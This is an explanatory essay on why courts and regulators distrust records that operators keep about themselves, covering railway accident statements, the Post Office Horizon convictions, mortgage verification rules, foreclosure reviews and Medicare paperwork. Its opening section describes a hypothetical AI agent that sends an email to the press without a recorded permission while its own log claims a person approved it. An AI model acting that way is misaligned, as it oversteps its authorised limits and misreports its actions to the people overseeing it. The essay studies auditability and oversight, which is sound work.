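# Why regulators reject operator-controlled records, and what that implies for AI oversight

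## What is an operator-controlled record, and why is it distrusted?

An operator-controlled record is one that an organisation writes or holds about its own activity, and that it could omit, change or delete without any outsider noticing. Examples include a railway's report on its own collision, a shop's till roll, and the log a company's software keeps of its own actions. The organisation running the activity is the *operator*, and the problem is that someone may later have to judge its conduct from a record it made itself. Courts, auditors and regulators handle such records constantly, because nobody else records most of what happens inside a firm, and they have developed rules about when to believe them. Those rules now have a new use, because companies that build or use AI systems hold much of the evidence about how those systems behave.

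### One approval and who recorded it

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that runs an AI agent, software in which an AI model carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email program. The agent summarises documents and emails them out, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Early in March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. According to its log, a named user confirmed the email in the chat window.

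The *writer* of a record is whichever person, organisation or software creates an entry in it. The agent wrote the entry recording a person's approval of that email, although the approval was supposed to restrain the agent. The firm stores the log, which makes it the *custodian*, and a custodian can edit, lose or withhold what it stores. An auditor who wants to know whether a person really approved the email is a *relying party*, someone who must act on the record without having seen the events, as are regulators, courts and insurers. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft logging standard that expired in October 2026, gives the usual complaint against such logs: the operator can alter them, no third party vouches for them, and nobody designed them for outsiders to check.

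A log has *integrity* if its entries are the ones the writer originally made. Engineers can get close to this with hash chains, which tie each entry to the one before it so that later edits show. *Completeness*, which means that the log contains every relevant event, is harder to achieve. An unaltered log can still be incomplete because, as Zhao puts it, "No field reveals an event that was never written." If an agent sends an email without logging it, there is no altered entry for an auditor to find.

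Entries can also leave out important details. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a set of training exercises for lawyers and records managers, describes a firm that logs the approver's name and the time of approval but not how long the approver had the request on screen. The firm can prove that somebody clicked, but not that anybody read the email. One exercise defends the proposition that an agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense", but questioning narrows this to the claim that somebody designed the log, so a challenger needs to see the design as well as the entries. The narrower claim seems right, because engineers drop fields from logs for reasons of cost and speed, and this leaves the same gap as dropping them with a lawsuit in mind.

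The auditor needs *corroboration*, which is support from a source that the record's writer does not control. Zhao's firm has two possible sources. Its authorisation server, the system that issues permissions, logs every permission a person has granted, and its mail gateway logs every delivery. The gateway logged the press email going out, but the server has no record of a permission covering it. If the server's log is complete, the firm's policy was broken and the statement about "every external email" is false. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, and Zhao concludes that nobody can decide that case.

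However, all three logs come from the same firm. The identity team exports one, the IT department exports another, and no outside party holds a copy of any of them. The gateway log can corroborate the agent's log when the concern is a misbehaving agent, but it corroborates very little when the concern is the firm itself, because the firm could rewrite all three.

In the example, one authenticated email sent without permission disproves the firm's claim, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm has to show that the records include every email and that each one complied. An operator's records can therefore be used to prove a violation much more easily than to prove compliance, and nearly all of the legal distrust concerns operators who offer their own records in their own favour.

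### What it means to reject a record

People who say that regulators "reject" such records may mean any of three rules. Under the strictest, the record does not count for a given purpose, however carefully the firm kept it. Under the second, it counts only with corroboration. US mortgage rules work partly this way, since they require third-party records, broadly those that someone other than the borrower, lender or broker prepared or reviewed. Under the third, the record counts only if the firm kept it under set conditions, for instance if the firm can show that the computer that produced it was working properly.

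Most regimes that distrust an operator's records still require the operator to keep them, and a single statute can both require records and limit their use. An American law of 1910 required railways to send the Interstate Commerce Commission a monthly report, under oath, on their accidents and the causes. The same law barred anyone from using those reports in a suit for damages. The US Supreme Court drew on this law in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the classic American case on a business that offers its own account of an accident it was involved in.

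### The railway's statement

American courts distrust secondhand statements in general. The rule against hearsay keeps out a statement made outside court when a party offers it to prove the truth of its contents, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. Applied strictly, the rule made the books of any large firm nearly useless as evidence. The Attorney General told Congress about a criminal prosecution that failed because none of a bank's 18 bookkeepers, who made entries by machine, could identify the relevant ones. Judge Learned Hand had noted in 1927 that modern business divides work so finely that no witness remembers a whole transaction, and only the records contain it. In 1936 Congress passed a statute admitting any record that a business made "in the regular course" of its affairs.

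On Christmas Day 1940, a locomotive hit a Ford coupe at a level crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts, injuring the driver and killing his wife. He sued, alleging that the train had not rung a bell, blown a whistle or shown a proper headlight. Two days after the collision, an assistant superintendent of the railway interviewed the train's engineer in the presence of a man from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the engineer signed a statement. The engineer died before the trial. The railway offered his statement as a business record and offered to prove that it routinely took such statements. The trial judge refused to admit it, the jury found for the husband, and both appeal courts upheld the refusal.

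The Supreme Court based its answer on the document's purpose. A railway needs accurate payrolls, bills of lading and accounts to operate, and that need makes them believable. The Court wrote of accident statements, "Their primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." Preparing such statements routinely was not enough to make them trustworthy. If it were, any business could routinely record its own version of every accident and put its defence before the jury without cross-examination.

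The court below had addressed motive more directly. In the Second Circuit's *Hoffman v. Palmer*, Judge Frank wrote that the business-records exception had always required that the person making the record have no strong reason to misstate the facts. He compared the engineer's statement to the "protests" that ships' crews drew up after a disaster, in which, an earlier judge had remarked, the waves were "almost always mountain high". He also compared two streetcar cases. In one, a court admitted a conductor's trip report to help settle whether a woman had been on board, because he had filled it in as bookkeeping with no dispute in view. In the other, the court excluded a conductor's accident report, although company rules required it and he had written it straight afterwards. Both conductors had a duty to write their reports, and the cases differed because only the second could foresee a lawsuit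 when he wrote his.

The two reasons lead to the same result in the dead engineer's case, but they can lead to different results for a modern log of approvals. Under the Supreme Court's test, much depends on whether the firm uses the log. The Court counted "internal controls" among the proper purposes of business records, so a log used to hold an email back until someone approves it looks like part of running the business. A log kept only to impress an inspector looks more like preparation for litigation. Under the Second Circuit's test, there is little motive to misstate an entry that software makes automatically before any dispute, and Frank said explicitly that making a record with a view to preserving evidence does not by itself disqualify it. The firm's interests enter earlier, when it decides what the software will record.

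Both strands survive in the current rule. Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018) lists statements that the hearsay rule does not exclude, and its paragraph (6) covers records of a regularly conducted activity. The party offering the record must show that someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event, and that making such records was a regular practice. Under subparagraph (E), as ComplexDiscovery describes it, a court can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source, or the way someone prepared it, makes it untrustworthy. So a court does not automatically exclude a record because its writer had a stake in the matter. The opponent has to show that the record is untrustworthy, which requires knowing something about how it was made. Even if the court admits the record, a jury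 can disbelieve it.

### The English presumption and the Post Office

England once had a stricter rule for computer evidence than anything in *Palmer*. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes its history. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 rejected computer-produced documents conditionally. A document was inadmissible as evidence of any fact in it unless the party offering it could show that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999 with effect from 2000.

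An old common-law presumption about machinery replaced it. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic wording, under which courts presume that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. When this is applied to computers, the prosecution does not have to prove anything about the system at first. If the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it was working.

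Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission in 1995 to support the change, in a letter that came to light in 2021 after a freedom of information request. According to the Law Gazette, there was concern at the time that prosecutions might fail merely on the technical requirements of the old section.

At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran those branches under contract, entered the day's business, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. When the cash fell short, the Post Office could prosecute the subpostmaster itself, without going through state prosecutors. It was therefore both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, and it and Fujitsu controlled the record used to prove the loss. Because courts presumed that the computer was working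 properly, the defendant had to find evidence of a fault in a system that only the other side could examine.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, according to Mayer Brown (2025) and the Law Gazette. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives a figure of more than 700, which probably covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions. There were about 90 convictions in the eleven years before 1999, according to Mayer Brown. The annual rate therefore rose more than sixfold after the accounting software changed, which might have been a reason to check the software.

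In December 2019, in the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The second finding is close to a definition of an operator-controlled record. The Court of Appeal began quashing subpostmasters' convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024.

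It is disputed how much the presumption is to blame. The UK government has attributed the miscarriages to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and has pointed out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, because section 69 would have required somebody to vouch for Horizon, and the Post Office maintained for years that the system was robust. But it understates how far the presumption depends on disclosure. Defendants had to produce evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case "without having proper access to the system", as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Subparagraph (E) of the American rule raises a milder form of the same difficulty,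 since it also requires the challenger to show what was wrong.

A group of nine experts had made a different objection in 2020, the Law Gazette reported. They called the presumption "unsafe" because it treats a computer as either working or not working, when all large systems contain faults that surface only sometimes. Horizon could add up correctly in most branches on most days and still be wrong about the branch at issue in a prosecution. The objection also applies, at least in part, to section 69, because "operating properly" makes nearly the same distinction.

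Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. It proposed that any change cover only material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, which devices merely capture. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to abolish the presumption and require courts to be reasonably satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable before admitting it. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through rules of court, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that, by the minister's account, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He observed that the criminal courts in both countries still function.

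The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, is warier. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof that the computer worked correctly in every case involving computer output. The committee approved some draft changes on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made at the end of June, did not change the hearsay rules. The presumption remained in force after the 2026 Act.

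### The case for believing the operator

The committee's caution rests on a respectable argument that most routine records are right. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar of evidence whom the Second Circuit quoted at length, gave three reasons. People who make the same kind of entry every day fall into habits of accuracy, and inertia makes the occasional convenient lie less likely. Customers and suppliers see the results and complain about mistakes, so a false entry can survive only as part of a thorough scheme. And a clerk who gets it wrong faces the anger of an employer who needs the books to be right. Chief Justice Tindal, an English judge, had said much the same of a clerk's entry in an office book, noting that telling the truth is less trouble than inventing something and that the other clerks could all read the book.

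These claims describe mechanisms, so we can check whether the mechanisms operated in a particular case, and they did not in *Palmer*. The engineer did not routinely describe fatal collisions, no customer was going to check his account, and his employer stood to benefit from a version that cleared the railway.

Horizon is the more troubling example because its records looked like exactly the sort Wigmore trusted. They were daily accounts that a large business relied on to run its branches. His second mechanism, that someone would catch a false entry, failed. The subpostmasters were placed to catch one, but the Post Office treated the discrepancy as evidence of their dishonesty. His third mechanism, the fear of being sacked, is weak for any machine because software has no such fear. Machine-made records need a substitute, such as testing or inspection, and the presumption let the Post Office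 go to court without showing one.

The other argument for accepting an operator's record is that no one else may have one. When the courts excluded the engineer's statement, they deprived the jury of the only account the driver of the train would ever give. Zhao makes the equivalent point about AI agents, whose actions may leave no trace outside the agent's own log. A regulator who refused all such logs would often be giving up a doubtful record for none, which can suit the operator very well. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece the details together from people who came forward. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

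## What must a mortgage lender prove with records it did not write?

By the time someone applies for a home loan and states an income, an employer has usually run a payroll, a tax authority has received a return and a bank has received the wages, so each has its own record. American law therefore makes the lender obtain those records. The *ability-to-repay rule*, section 1026.43 of the federal consumer-credit rules called Regulation Z, forbids most home loans unless the lender first makes a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. The lender must check the facts behind that determination mainly against documents that neither it nor the borrower wrote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, publishes it with its official interpretations in *§ 1026.43 Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling*.

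### Lending on the borrower's word

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders made "stated-income" loans, in which the borrower wrote an income on the application and the lender agreed not to check it. These loans were originally meant for self-employed people, whose incomes are often hard to document, but lenders later offered them to ordinary wage earners too.

The Mortgage Asset Research Institute, a company that collected data on mortgage fraud, reported in 2006 that one lender had compared 100 of its stated-income loans with the borrowers' tax records. Ninety of the borrowers had overstated their income by at least 5 percent, and almost 60 had overstated it by more than half. The lender could have asked for those tax records before lending. Because the sample came from a single lender, it cannot give a rate for the whole market.

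The lender had little reason to ask for proof of income. The borrower wanted the house, the broker earned a fee when the loan closed, and the lender often sold the loan to investors. All three gained from a high income figure, while the investors who would bear the loss had no part in the application. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the CFPB's rule took effect in January 2014. The rule covers most loans secured by a home, but not home-equity lines of credit, reverse mortgages, bridge loans of a year or less, or loans made mainly for business.

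### What counts as a third-party record

The rule defines a *third-party record* in four ways. The main one covers a document prepared or reviewed by an "appropriate person" other than the borrower, the lender, the mortgage broker, or an agent of the lender or broker. Because a review is enough, a profit-and-loss statement written by a self-employed borrower counts if an accountant reviews it, but not if the only reviewer is a spouse who isn't an accountant. The definition allows the accountant to work for the borrower, as will often be the case. The CFPB seems to trust that the accountant's professional standing will outweigh the influence of being paid by the borrower.

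A copy of a tax return also counts if the borrower filed it with the federal or a state tax authority, even though the borrower wrote it. The likely reason is that overstating income on the return to get a larger loan would also increase the borrower's tax bill.

The remaining two parts of the definition are odder because they count records that the lender itself wrote as "third-party" records. One covers the lender's records of an account that the borrower holds with it, such as a savings account or an existing mortgage. Including these makes more sense in light of *Palmer v. Hoffman*, where the Supreme Court considered what a record was for. A bank keeps account balances because it can't run accounts without them, and the customer sees the statements and will complain about mistakes. But when the same bank's underwriter, the employee who assesses the loan, writes a memo estimating the customer's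 income, the purpose is to justify the loan.

The last part lets an employer's own records of the job and the pay count when the borrower works for the lender or the broker. The argument from purpose is weaker here, at least for a small brokerage that earns a commission on a loan to one of its staff. Without this part, though, bank employees couldn't use their payroll records to get a mortgage from their own bank.

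### What the lender has to verify

The lender must consider eight things, including income or assets, employment, existing debts, credit history and the monthly cost of the new loan with its taxes and insurance. Paragraph (c)(3) requires it to verify the information it relies on with "reasonably reliable third-party records". Paragraph (c)(4) applies the same standard to the amounts of income and assets and lists suitable records, such as tax forms, payslips, bank records and letters from benefit agencies. The lender has to verify only what it relies on, so if a borrower's salary alone supports the loan, it does not have to verify a bonus. The records must also be about the individual borrower, so the lender cannot use the average wage at the borrower's employer in place of a payslip.

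The lender needs no outside document in two cases. In one, it may confirm by telephone that the borrower still has the job, as long as it writes down what it learned. The lender then writes and keeps the only record of the call. This exception covers employment status, not the amount of pay, and a sceptical examiner could also ring the employer.

The other concession is that the lender can take the borrower's word for a debt that doesn't appear on the credit report. The borrower has nothing to gain by inventing a debt, but could gain by exaggerating their income, so only the debt is believable without outside records.

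A record from the right source may still not prove what the lender needs to know. The CFPB gives the example of an unidentified $5,000 deposit in a borrower's account. The bank's record proves that the money arrived, but the lender can't treat it as income without some basis for concluding that it isn't, say, the proceeds of another loan. Government records can also be incomplete. Some homeowners finance improvements through an arrangement called PACE and repay the money with their property taxes. A lender that knows about such an arrangement can't rely on official tax information that omits it.

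A complete set of documents does not guarantee that the determination was reasonable either. A borrower's own statement that the loan is affordable carries no weight, but the borrower's later payment record does. A default soon after closing may establish a prima facie case that the determination was unreasonable, which the lender must then answer, and it could do so by pointing to a sudden job loss. A long run of on-time payments counts in the lender's favour but is not conclusive, because the borrower may have kept up only by going without food or heat.

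### One loan file

Suppose Ana Ruiz, a hospital technician who runs a catering business at weekends, applies to borrow $200,000 over 30 years at a fixed 7 percent. The CFPB calculates the monthly payment on such a loan as $1,331. Property tax and insurance add $369. Her credit report shows a car loan costing $350 a month, and on the application she lists another $250 a month that she owes her brother. Her monthly obligations would total $2,300.

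Ruiz claims to earn $9,000 a month, $5,500 from a salary and $3,500 from catering. The lender's file contains five records relevant to this claim.

| Record | Contents | What the lender can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Income claim on the application | $9,000 a month | Nothing by itself, because Ruiz wrote it and no third party reviewed it. |
| Payslip | $5,500 gross for last month | The amount of her salary. The hospital wrote it, and it counts even if she hands it over herself. |
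| Tax transcript, a summary of her filed return issued by the tax authority | Last year's wages of $63,600 and catering profit of $9,600 | Both kinds of income. The catering comes to $800 a month. |
| Bank statement | A balance of $14,000, regular wages, and one unexplained deposit of $5,000 | Her savings, and support for the payslip. The deposit is not income until the lender finds out what it was. |
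| Underwriter's note | "Hospital confirmed by phone that she still works there. Catering is growing; $3,500 looks fair." | Her employment status. The remark about catering shows how the underwriter reasoned and proves nothing about her income. |

The lender can support $6,300 of monthly income, with $5,500 from the payslip and $800 from the transcript. Ruiz's obligations are 26 percent of the income she claimed but 37 percent of the supported income. This part of the rule sets no maximum ratio, so the lender may still make the loan, but it has to justify the decision using the 37 percent ratio.

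The underwriter could be right about the catering. Ruiz could ask an accountant to review a profit-and-loss statement for the current year, and the lender could use a higher figure if the statement supported it. The $5,000 might be a customer's payment for a wedding, but that would be revenue, and she would still have had to buy the food.

Most of the rule's burden falls on people like Ruiz, whose documents show their earnings late or never in full. The CFPB makes some allowance for this by letting lenders spread seasonal income over twelve months and accepting receipts from cheque-cashing and money-transfer services. Critics want it to allow more. The White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, an executive order of March 2026, directs the CFPB to consider tailoring the ability-to-repay requirements for smaller banks. The order contends that recent rules have kept credit from some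 creditworthy borrowers, according to Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights* (2026). The agency asked for public comment in July, and its regulatory agenda scheduled early work on the rule for August, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) reported. The request for comment does not change the rule, and any change for smaller banks would need a further rulemaking.

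### Whose hands the payslip passed through

Regulation Z lets Ruiz deliver her own payslip, so she could alter it before the lender receives it. The regulation defines a third-party record by who prepared or reviewed it, regardless of who delivers it. The only protection against tampering is the general requirement that the record be reasonably reliable.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures lenders against default on certain mortgages, goes further, since it pays when a forged payslip leads to a bad loan. Its conditions are in the *Single Family Housing Policy Handbook 4000.1*, which the US housing department, HUD, revises regularly. The 2015 version of the handbook's section *II.A.1.a. Applications and Disclosures* bars lenders from using documents about a borrower's employment, income, assets or credit if unknown parties or "Interested Parties" have handled them, or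 if they have passed through those parties' equipment. Interested parties include the seller, the builder and the estate agent, who all want the sale to go through. For third-party verifications, such as a form that an employer completes and returns to the lender, the borrower may not handle the document either.

If Ruiz's estate agent emails her payslip to an FHA lender, the lender has to obtain another copy by a different route, even if the hospital wrote every figure and nobody changed one. The rule will exclude many genuine documents, but the lender only has to find out where a document came from, which is much easier than finding out whether somebody has altered it. The idea predates email. FHA's previous handbook, 4155.1, contained a similar ban, and the mention of "equipment" makes most sense for fax machines.

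HUD has kept amending the current handbook. An update that took effect in November 2025 made minor policy changes, according to TENA's *FHA Updates Single Family Housing Policy Handbook* (2025). FHA (2026) announced 14 more policy letters in June 2026, intended partly to reduce costs.

Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, takes a position between the two. Its *Selling Guide* accepts a payslip that the borrower has downloaded from the internet, as long as the information originally came from a third party such as the employer's payroll department. This suits the way most people now get their payslips, but the borrower still handles the file before the lender receives it.

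### The records a lender keeps about itself

These restrictions govern how a lender proves facts about the borrower. To prove that it carried out the checks, the lender relies on a file that it assembled and stores itself, and the law mainly requires it to keep that file. Regulation Z requires lenders to keep evidence of compliance with the ability-to-repay rule for three years after the loan closes. Under its official commentary, a lender that used a wage form to verify income must be able to reproduce the form, not just the figure copied from it. A prudent lender keeps the file longer, because a borrower facing foreclosure can raise a violation as a defence even after those three years.

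Regulation B, which implements the ban on discrimination in lending, covers both personal and business credit, according to BankersOnline's *Part 1002*. The regulation generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. For business credit, the period is usually 12 months.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act also requires lenders above a certain size to record each application in a register, with details such as the loan amount, the decision, and the applicant's income, race and sex. They submit the register to regulators every year and keep a copy for three years. The lender that made the decision must report the application. In one of the CFPB's examples, a lender turns down an application without passing it on to the lender in whose name the loan would have closed, so the lender that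 turned it down must report it.

Regulators have little choice about relying on these records, since nobody outside the lender knows why it refused someone. But examiners check the register by comparing a sample of its entries with the loan files. To check ability to repay, they look at whether the documents support the income that the underwriter used. To check for discrimination, they compare files from similar applicants who got different answers. These checks work because a loan file contains many documents that other people wrote. A lender that wanted to falsify a file thoroughly would have to forge a payslip and a tax transcript as well as its own notes.

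An application that the lender never entered in the register is harder to detect, because there may be no file to compare. An examiner would need a record held outside the lender, such as a credit bureau's invoice for a report on someone who does not appear in the lender's records.

### Robo-signing and the reviewers the banks hired

In a foreclosure, the lender's side makes the claims about money, usually through a *servicer*, the company that collects the payments. In states where a court must approve the foreclosure, the servicer files sworn statements about the loan and the debt, based on its own records. The law expects the person who signs these statements to have checked them.

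In September 2010, allegations emerged that staff at several large mortgage servicers had signed foreclosure documents without verifying the details in them. *Foreclosure Review* (2013), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how employees or contractors signed the documents automatically, a practice that became notorious as "robo-signing". Many of the underlying accounts may have been correct, but the signatures did not corroborate them, because the signers had not made the checks they were attesting to.

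Bank regulators told the servicers to assess themselves and then sent examiners into 14 of the largest, where they found serious weaknesses. Starting in April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed consent orders on a total of 16 servicers. The orders required each servicer to hire an outside consultant to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers whom its errors had harmed financially. The servicers paid for this Independent Foreclosure Review. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*, regulators required consultants so that servicers "would not be reviewing their own decisions".

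The servicers chose the reviewers, however, subject to a veto. Each servicer proposed a firm, which had to list all its previous work for that servicer. At the servicers it supervised, the Federal Reserve ruled out firms that would be assessing their own earlier work, such as procedures they had helped design. Other past business did not necessarily disqualify a firm, though many lawmakers thought it should have, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014). The OCC dismissed one consultant in May 2012 over concerns about its independence.

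It is hard to tell whether the payments biased the results. A consultant might be lenient with a client in the hope of more work, but fees depended mainly on the number of files, which gave the consultant a reason to keep looking. When a consultant found an error, the servicer could respond only with more documents. Federal Reserve staff rechecked samples of completed files, including files in which the consultant had found no harm.

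The bigger limitation was that the consultants were reading files the servicers had kept. If a servicer had lost a borrower's request for easier terms, its file might contain no sign of the request. The regulators partly made up for this by inviting borrowers to ask for a review, and about half a million did. Errors that had cost the borrower money appeared in 4.4 percent of the completed files that consultants had picked and 5.2 percent of those that borrowers had asked for. The rate was slightly higher in the files borrowers asked for, even though the consultants had been told to concentrate on high-risk cases.

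GAO found that a single file could run to more than 2,000 pages, and that one consultant used about 2,600 test questions while another used 16,000. At four servicers, a full review took an average of 44 hours. By the end of 2012, consultants for the 13 servicers that were about to settle had finished 103,820 of 738,231 files, or 14 percent, and had found harmful errors in 4,670 of those they finished.

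Among the six servicers that the Federal Reserve supervised, alone or jointly with the OCC, the rates ranged from zero at HSBC to 11.4 percent at GMAC Mortgage, whose review continued into 2013. The consultants warned that the rates were not comparable because they had used different methods. A low rate could therefore reflect how a consultant looked for mistakes rather than how few the servicer had made. GAO partly blamed the regulators, which had issued broad guidance, revised it during the reviews and had no objective way to compare the consultants' sampling.

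The consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). That is roughly $15,000 for each file they had finished by the end of the year, although the money also paid for much half-finished work. OCC staff expected the reviews to take at least one to two more years, and the regulators estimated that borrowers would receive little compared with the consultants' cost. During 2013 the regulators ended the reviews at 15 of the 16 servicers, which agreed instead to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion of other help, such as easier loan terms. The remaining servicer, OneWest, continued its review.

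The cash averaged a little under $900 a borrower, and payments ranged from $300 to $125,000. GAO tested the regulators' main assumptions and judged the total to be within a reasonable range. It calculated that payments would have come to $3.7 billion at the highest error rate reported for any servicer. The Wall Street Journal, working from a draft of the GAO report, emphasised a less favourable estimate that a full review could have produced another $1.5 billion. The reviews could not establish which estimate was more accurate, because 14 percent of the files were finished and there was no common method.

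The settlement ended the effort to find out what had happened to each borrower. For most servicers, the regulators defined 11 categories of possible harm by loan characteristics, and the servicers used their own data to sort borrowers into them. For the $6 billion of other help, GAO found that the regulators were verifying the servicers' written policies without testing whether staff followed them. Most servicers GAO interviewed expected to meet their share through foreclosure-prevention work they were already doing.

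## Which records do health regulators and payers refuse to rely on?

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays for a power wheelchair only if the patient needs one. The company selling the wheelchair profits if Medicare agrees to pay, and Medicare doesn't accept the company's own paperwork as sufficient proof of need. Drug regulators have a harder problem because the company that wants a drug approved also organises the trials. They have to use its data, so they concentrate on making sure the company can't change the data unnoticed.

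### The wheelchair supplier's paperwork

In 1998 and 1999, Maximum Comfort supplied power wheelchairs to Medicare patients in California, Oregon and Nevada. With each claim it sent a "certificate of medical necessity", a form on which the supplier described the equipment and the patient's doctor filled in the medical section and signed. CIGNA, the insurer that processed these claims for Medicare, paid at first, but then audited 30 of 236 claims and concluded that the company had not shown a medical need in 22 of them. From this sample CIGNA calculated an overpayment of $640,457, which it cut to $548,555 after the company produced more documents. A second audit, of 182 claims, added $237,229.

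In *Maximum Comfort Inc. v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (Canby, 2007), the Ninth Circuit rejected the company's argument that a signed certificate was conclusive. Two other appeals courts had already rejected that argument, though a federal district court had accepted it in this case. The statute restricted what a supplier could write on the certificate but didn't specify what a completed certificate proved. Another provision barred payment for unnecessary equipment regardless of anything else in the Medicare law. The company also couldn't claim it didn't know the certificate was insufficient, because CIGNA's manual had warned suppliers that the patient's record had to contain clinical information as well.

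A doctor had signed every one of these certificates, so the distrust went beyond documents that the supplier wrote alone. The likely reason is that a doctor can sign a form in a few seconds and the form exists only to get a claim paid, whereas doctors write clinical notes to treat the patient. The Supreme Court made much the same distinction in *Palmer v. Hoffman* between a railway's payroll and its accident statements.

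### Two versions of the rule

Under the current rule of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), neither a doctor's order, nor a statement prepared by the supplier, nor a doctor's attestation "by itself provides sufficient documentation of medical necessity", even if signed. The patient's medical record must contain information that supports the need and backs up what the statement claims. The rule is in chapter 5, section 5.9 of CMS's Program Integrity Manual, and its text appears in *Updates to the Medical Record Documentation Guidance Within Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2025).

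The stricter version that people often quote comes from the private contractors that process the claims. Noridian, one of the two current contractors, says on its *Medical Records* page that supplier-produced records and attestation letters "are deemed not to be part of a medical record" for payment purposes, even if the prescribing doctor signed them. Noridian's older template, *Standard Documentation Language for Local Coverage Determinations*, printed that sentence under a heading that cited sections 5.7 to 5.9 of the manual, which may be why people attribute it to the manual. Section 5.9 does not contain it.

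The two versions lead to the same result in most cases. A supplier whose only evidence is its own statement loses under both. The results could differ when the doctor's notes support the need in general terms and the supplier's statement adds a detail, such as the width of a doorway. Under the manual, a reviewer could give the detail some weight if the notes were consistent with it. Under the contractor's version, the detail is not part of the medical record.

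CGS, the other contractor, repeats the manual's milder wording in *Supplier Documentation* (2026) and adds financial interest as a reason. Records from suppliers or health professionals "with a financial interest in the claim outcome" are not sufficient by themselves. This applies to some clinicians as well as suppliers, whether or not they are honest.

### What counts as corroboration

To support a claim, the medical record should include the diagnosis, how long the patient has had the condition, whether it is getting worse, what the patient can't do, and which other treatments the patient has tried. The notes can come from a hospital, nursing home or home health agency as well as from the doctor who ordered the equipment. CMS's *Standard Documentation Requirements for All Claims Submitted to DME MACs* (2017), the contractors' joint article, requires entries that justify the first payment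 to have been made on or before the day the equipment was supplied.

Suppose a supplier's form lists a patient as unable to propel a manual wheelchair. A clinic note from the month before, describing arthritis in both shoulders and a failed attempt to use a manual chair, would corroborate the form. A letter that the same doctor wrote after the audit began would not, even if it contained the same facts. Notes made on a tick-box template are part of the medical record, but CGS warns that they may not include enough detail to show that the patient qualifies.

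Medicare has sometimes had to stop reviewers from asking for too many signatures. Under chapter 5 in CMS's *Updates to Chapters 4, 5, 8, 15, and Exhibits* (2020), a doctor's certification for home oxygen had to include a laboratory measurement of the patient's blood oxygen, and reviewers had to look for support elsewhere in the medical record. They could not refuse a claim merely because the doctor hadn't signed the laboratory report. The doctor's signature would have added little to the laboratory's measurement.

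CMS abolished the certificates of medical necessity in January 2023, so suppliers no longer send them, but the rule against relying on attestations alone remained in force.

Congress has made one exception for people with a financial interest. Orthotists and prosthetists, who fit braces and artificial limbs, are often paid for the device as well as the fitting. Since 2018 the law has counted their notes as part of the medical record when Medicare decides whether such a device is necessary, although CMS didn't add this to section 5.9 until July 2025. The notes count "to support" the documentation of doctors and certain other clinicians, so they can add detail to it but can't easily replace it. The exception makes sense because the prosthetist who measures and fits a limb will often know more about the patient's needs than the doctor who ordered it.

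The rule mainly burdens suppliers, who can lose payment because of gaps in notes that somebody else wrote and keeps. The supplier bears that loss unless it warned the patient in writing beforehand that Medicare would probably refuse to pay, in which case the patient may have to pay. CIGNA acknowledged the problem in a 1997 newsletter quoted in the Maximum Comfort case, explaining that the supplier had to prove the need because the doctor was not liable.

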